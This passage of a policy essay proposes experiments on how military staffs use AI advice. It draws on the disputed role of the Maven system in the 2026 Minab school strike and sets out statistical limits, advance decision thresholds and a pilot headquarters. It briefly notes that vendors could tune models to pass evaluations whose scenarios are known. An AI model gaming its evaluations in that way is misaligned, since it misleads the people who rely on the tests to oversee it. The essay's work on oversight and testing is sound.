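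The international commitments are looser. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of other states have endorsed. Under the declaration, people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand its limits well enough to make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough. Researchers could test this by giving staffs different amounts of training, then planting errors in the model's advice to see how many each group catches.

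In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A commander who read a model's plan for ten seconds and signed it would meet the standard Bessent described. If the United States and China ever negotiate a text, evidence about how much time and information a commander needs to catch a bad plan would help them write a stricter requirement.

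### What the Minab strike shows about the demand for evidence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. More than 120 children were killed, according to most reports. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

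The role of AI is disputed. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this account, though AI is the only cause given in its headline. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the Maven system had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, believes a human made the final decision.

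These accounts could all be true. Maven could have worked as designed and recommended the school because its data were out of date, and an officer could have approved the recommendation. If so, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the children.

Even the full findings might not show whether AI made the mistake more likely. Without AI, analysts using the same old images might have picked the same building, or they might have spent more hours on the target and noticed the school. An experiment could test this by giving assisted and unassisted teams the same target folder with an outdated image in it.

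US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may well be sensible, but a checking tool that relies on the same outdated images would confirm the error. Planting outdated images would also show whether the new checks work.

Politicians want to know more. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026, *Questions for Congress*) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials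 about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

So far, the demand is mostly for an account of what happened and for rules. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems as a subject. But the seven documents submitted for the record are news articles, UN and Red Cross papers, a joint statement by campaigners and a summary of research on Boko Haram's use of AI. None is an experiment on how a military staff uses a model's advice. Lawmakers who want such experiments will probably have to order them.

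### What a clean record proves

A study in which no disaster occurred would give a defence ministry only limited reassurance. Suppose 60 assisted teams play the convoy game and none starts a war. If the true chance of a disaster is p per game, the chance of n games without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent and 60 games, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or slightly under 5 per cent. A disaster rate much above 5 per cent would therefore rarely produce this result, but a much lower rate easily could.

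The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is approximately 3/n.

| Games without a disaster | Highest plausible rate per game | Chance of at least one disaster in 20 crises at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% | 64% |
| 300 | About 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 2% |

The last column assumes that real crises are as dangerous as the game, which running more games cannot establish. If the assisted teams start no wars, researchers can learn about the model's effect only if the unassisted teams start some. If 60 unassisted teams also start none, the model may still have made a disaster several times as likely without the study detecting it.

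No armed force will run 3,000 games with full staffs, but researchers can estimate the risk in two parts. They can run the model alone thousands of times to find out how often it recommends something disastrous, and plant a disastrous recommendation in every staff game to find out how often teams act on it. Suppose the model never recommends firing without warning in 3,000 runs. The true rate is then probably below 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that 12 of 60 teams in the staff games follow a planted recommendation to fire without warning, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 per cent. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 0.03 per cent, or three disasters in 10,000 crises.

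This limit is much tighter than 60 clean games could give, but the 3,000 runs have to cover many different crises, because a model that is safe in one may not be safe in another. The calculation also leaves out disasters that build up from several small errors, such as a missing notice, a misread email and an outdated fuel deadline, none of which looks disastrous alone.

### Agreeing on a threshold first

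After a study, people tend to read the result as support for what they already wanted. A vendor can argue that speed justifies eight extra needless attacks per hundred games, while a critic can call two extra attacks intolerable. If the ministry states in advance what it will do after each result, neither can later change what counts as acceptable.

Suppose a ministry will accept a model only if the model raises the share of teams that needlessly fire on the boats by less than 10 percentage points. Researchers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for this effect, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The ministry approves the model for drafting options if the whole interval lies below 10 points, and bars it from that task if the whole interval lies above 10. If the interval includes 10, the ministry allows only retrieval and summaries until researchers have run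 more games.

| Unassisted teams that fire | Assisted teams that fire | Increase, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 2 points (−4 to 8) | Approve |
| 20 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 12 points (5 to 19) | Retrieval and summaries only |
| 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 20 points (12 to 28) | Bar from drafting options |
| 6 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 3 points (−8 to 14) | Retrieval and summaries only |

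The first and last rows show similar increases but lead to different decisions, because 64 teams per group can't rule out a large harm. The rule for unclear results therefore matters as much as the threshold. If an unclear result led to unrestricted use, anyone who wanted the model approved would have a reason to keep the study small.

Ten points is also a very lenient limit, since it would let the model almost double the number of teams that fire on rescuers. A limit of five points would be easier to defend but would require a much larger study. Even if the model had no effect, researchers would need about 560 teams per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the increase was below five points, compared with about 140 for ten.

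Researchers can calculate the cost of testing each limit, but ministers or senior commanders should decide how many needless attacks to risk in exchange for faster staff work, because that is a political question. They should publish their decision before the first game.

### Do results come too late?

An official could object that such studies won't matter, because the systems are already in use and the models change within months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A study with 128 teams might take 18 months. In May the Pentagon also raised the number of AI vendors authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so a study of one model would cover only a small part of what officers use.

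Senior officials may not want to wait, either. Basumallik and colleagues quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim, in a strategy memo, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this will not delay a model for 18 months because a study found that a few lieutenants failed to question a fuel estimate.

This is a good argument against relying on one large study, but it doesn't make the results useless. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, so it can change a fielded system when it wants to. Rules about review time, or about whether the commander sees the original reports, can also outlast any particular model.

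Findings that depend on the model need repeated testing. Kane and Chaudhry consider "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for models that change constantly. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* and CSIS also call for routine testing, but there may be no one to do it. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the June memorandum made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to run it and directed no money to it.

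Much of the work could fit into the 30 days. Testers would start by running the old and new versions on the same crisis reports, without officers. If the old version left out an important notice in 20 of 1,000 runs and the new one left it out in 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance, and the testers would hold the update until several staffs had played a crisis game with it. If the new version's error rate stayed within a limit set beforehand, officers could start using it at once. A full comparison with unassisted teams could follow every year or two.

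Tests without officers can't detect a model that makes the same number of mistakes but argues for them more persuasively. The testers would also have to keep their scenarios secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could tune their models to pass. Still, the Pentagon would learn more from a quick test followed by an occasional large one than from a single study of a model it no longer uses.

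### A pilot headquarters

Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for new kinds of AI-enabled staff. They think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. A smaller staff would be easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to find. But the staff could also fail when the network goes down or a section chief is lost, because nobody would be left to take over the work.

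Officers at a pilot headquarters would already have clearances and access to the deployed system, and testers could try each update there before it reached other commands. The commander could also act on a result immediately, by changing the review time or ending the model's use for a task, and see whether the errors stopped.

Like the 101st Airborne exercise, though, the pilot on its own would have no comparison group. The headquarters should therefore draw lots before each exercise to decide whether the staff uses the model. Even 40 exercises, half of them assisted, would reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and the results would cover only one headquarters. The model should stay available in a real crisis, because withholding a useful tool for an experiment would then be hard to justify.

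The pilot could also test staff cuts before they become permanent. The full staff would work with the model in some exercises, and a reduced staff would in others. In both, the organisers would cut the network for 40 minutes or remove the logistics chief halfway through the night. The Pentagon should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance it would accept from the reduced staff under those conditions, because experienced officers who have left are much harder to replace than a model.
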